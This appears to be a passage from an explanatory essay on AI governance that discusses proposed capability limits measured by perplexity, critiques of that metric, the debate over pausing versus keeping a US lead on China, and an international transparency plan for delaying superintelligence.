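OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed a different approach on 30 November, The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). Laboratories would agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing adequate safeguards. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. They suggested measuring ability by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

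A limit of this kind would shrink the gaps in capability between individual models while it held, because leaders would stop at it and followers would catch up. But two laboratories with equally capable models could still have very different numbers of chips, which the limit would not change. If the limit later rose for everyone at once, the laboratories would resume progress from roughly the same capability. If it rose only for the first company to prove its safeguards, that company would have more capable AI than anyone else was allowed to build.

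Anthropic's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) argues that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. It also argues that a limit based on perplexity would probably push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning, which could widen the differences that perplexity doesn't capture.

None of these rules would bind Chinese companies unless China agreed to them. Amodei opposes a general pause, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, objects that making the risks very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead over China. In December the best Chinese open-weight model was 93 days behind the best closed one. If a 90-day wait delayed American progress by the full 90 days, a single wait would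 use up nearly all of that gap. The actual delay would be shorter, because researchers and older models would keep working during the wait, but every new generation would have its own wait.

Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused and seemed determined to race, he would have the United States resume research as slowly as it could without losing. He treats the lead as time to spend on safety. Amodei also wants to spend some of the lead on safety, but keep enough to stay ahead.

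The AI Futures Project, where Lifland works and Kokotajlo is executive director, has published "AI 2040," a plan for delaying superintelligence. On a Lawfare podcast about the plan, the host described its central idea as extreme transparency between the United States and China about AI research, so that neither feels it has to race. If this worked, the two countries could advance together, and neither would need to dominate the other. Enforcing the agreement would still require a way to detect and stop secret projects anywhere in the world. An authority that could do this would have one of the powers Bostrom ascribes to a singleton, even if it controlled nothing else.
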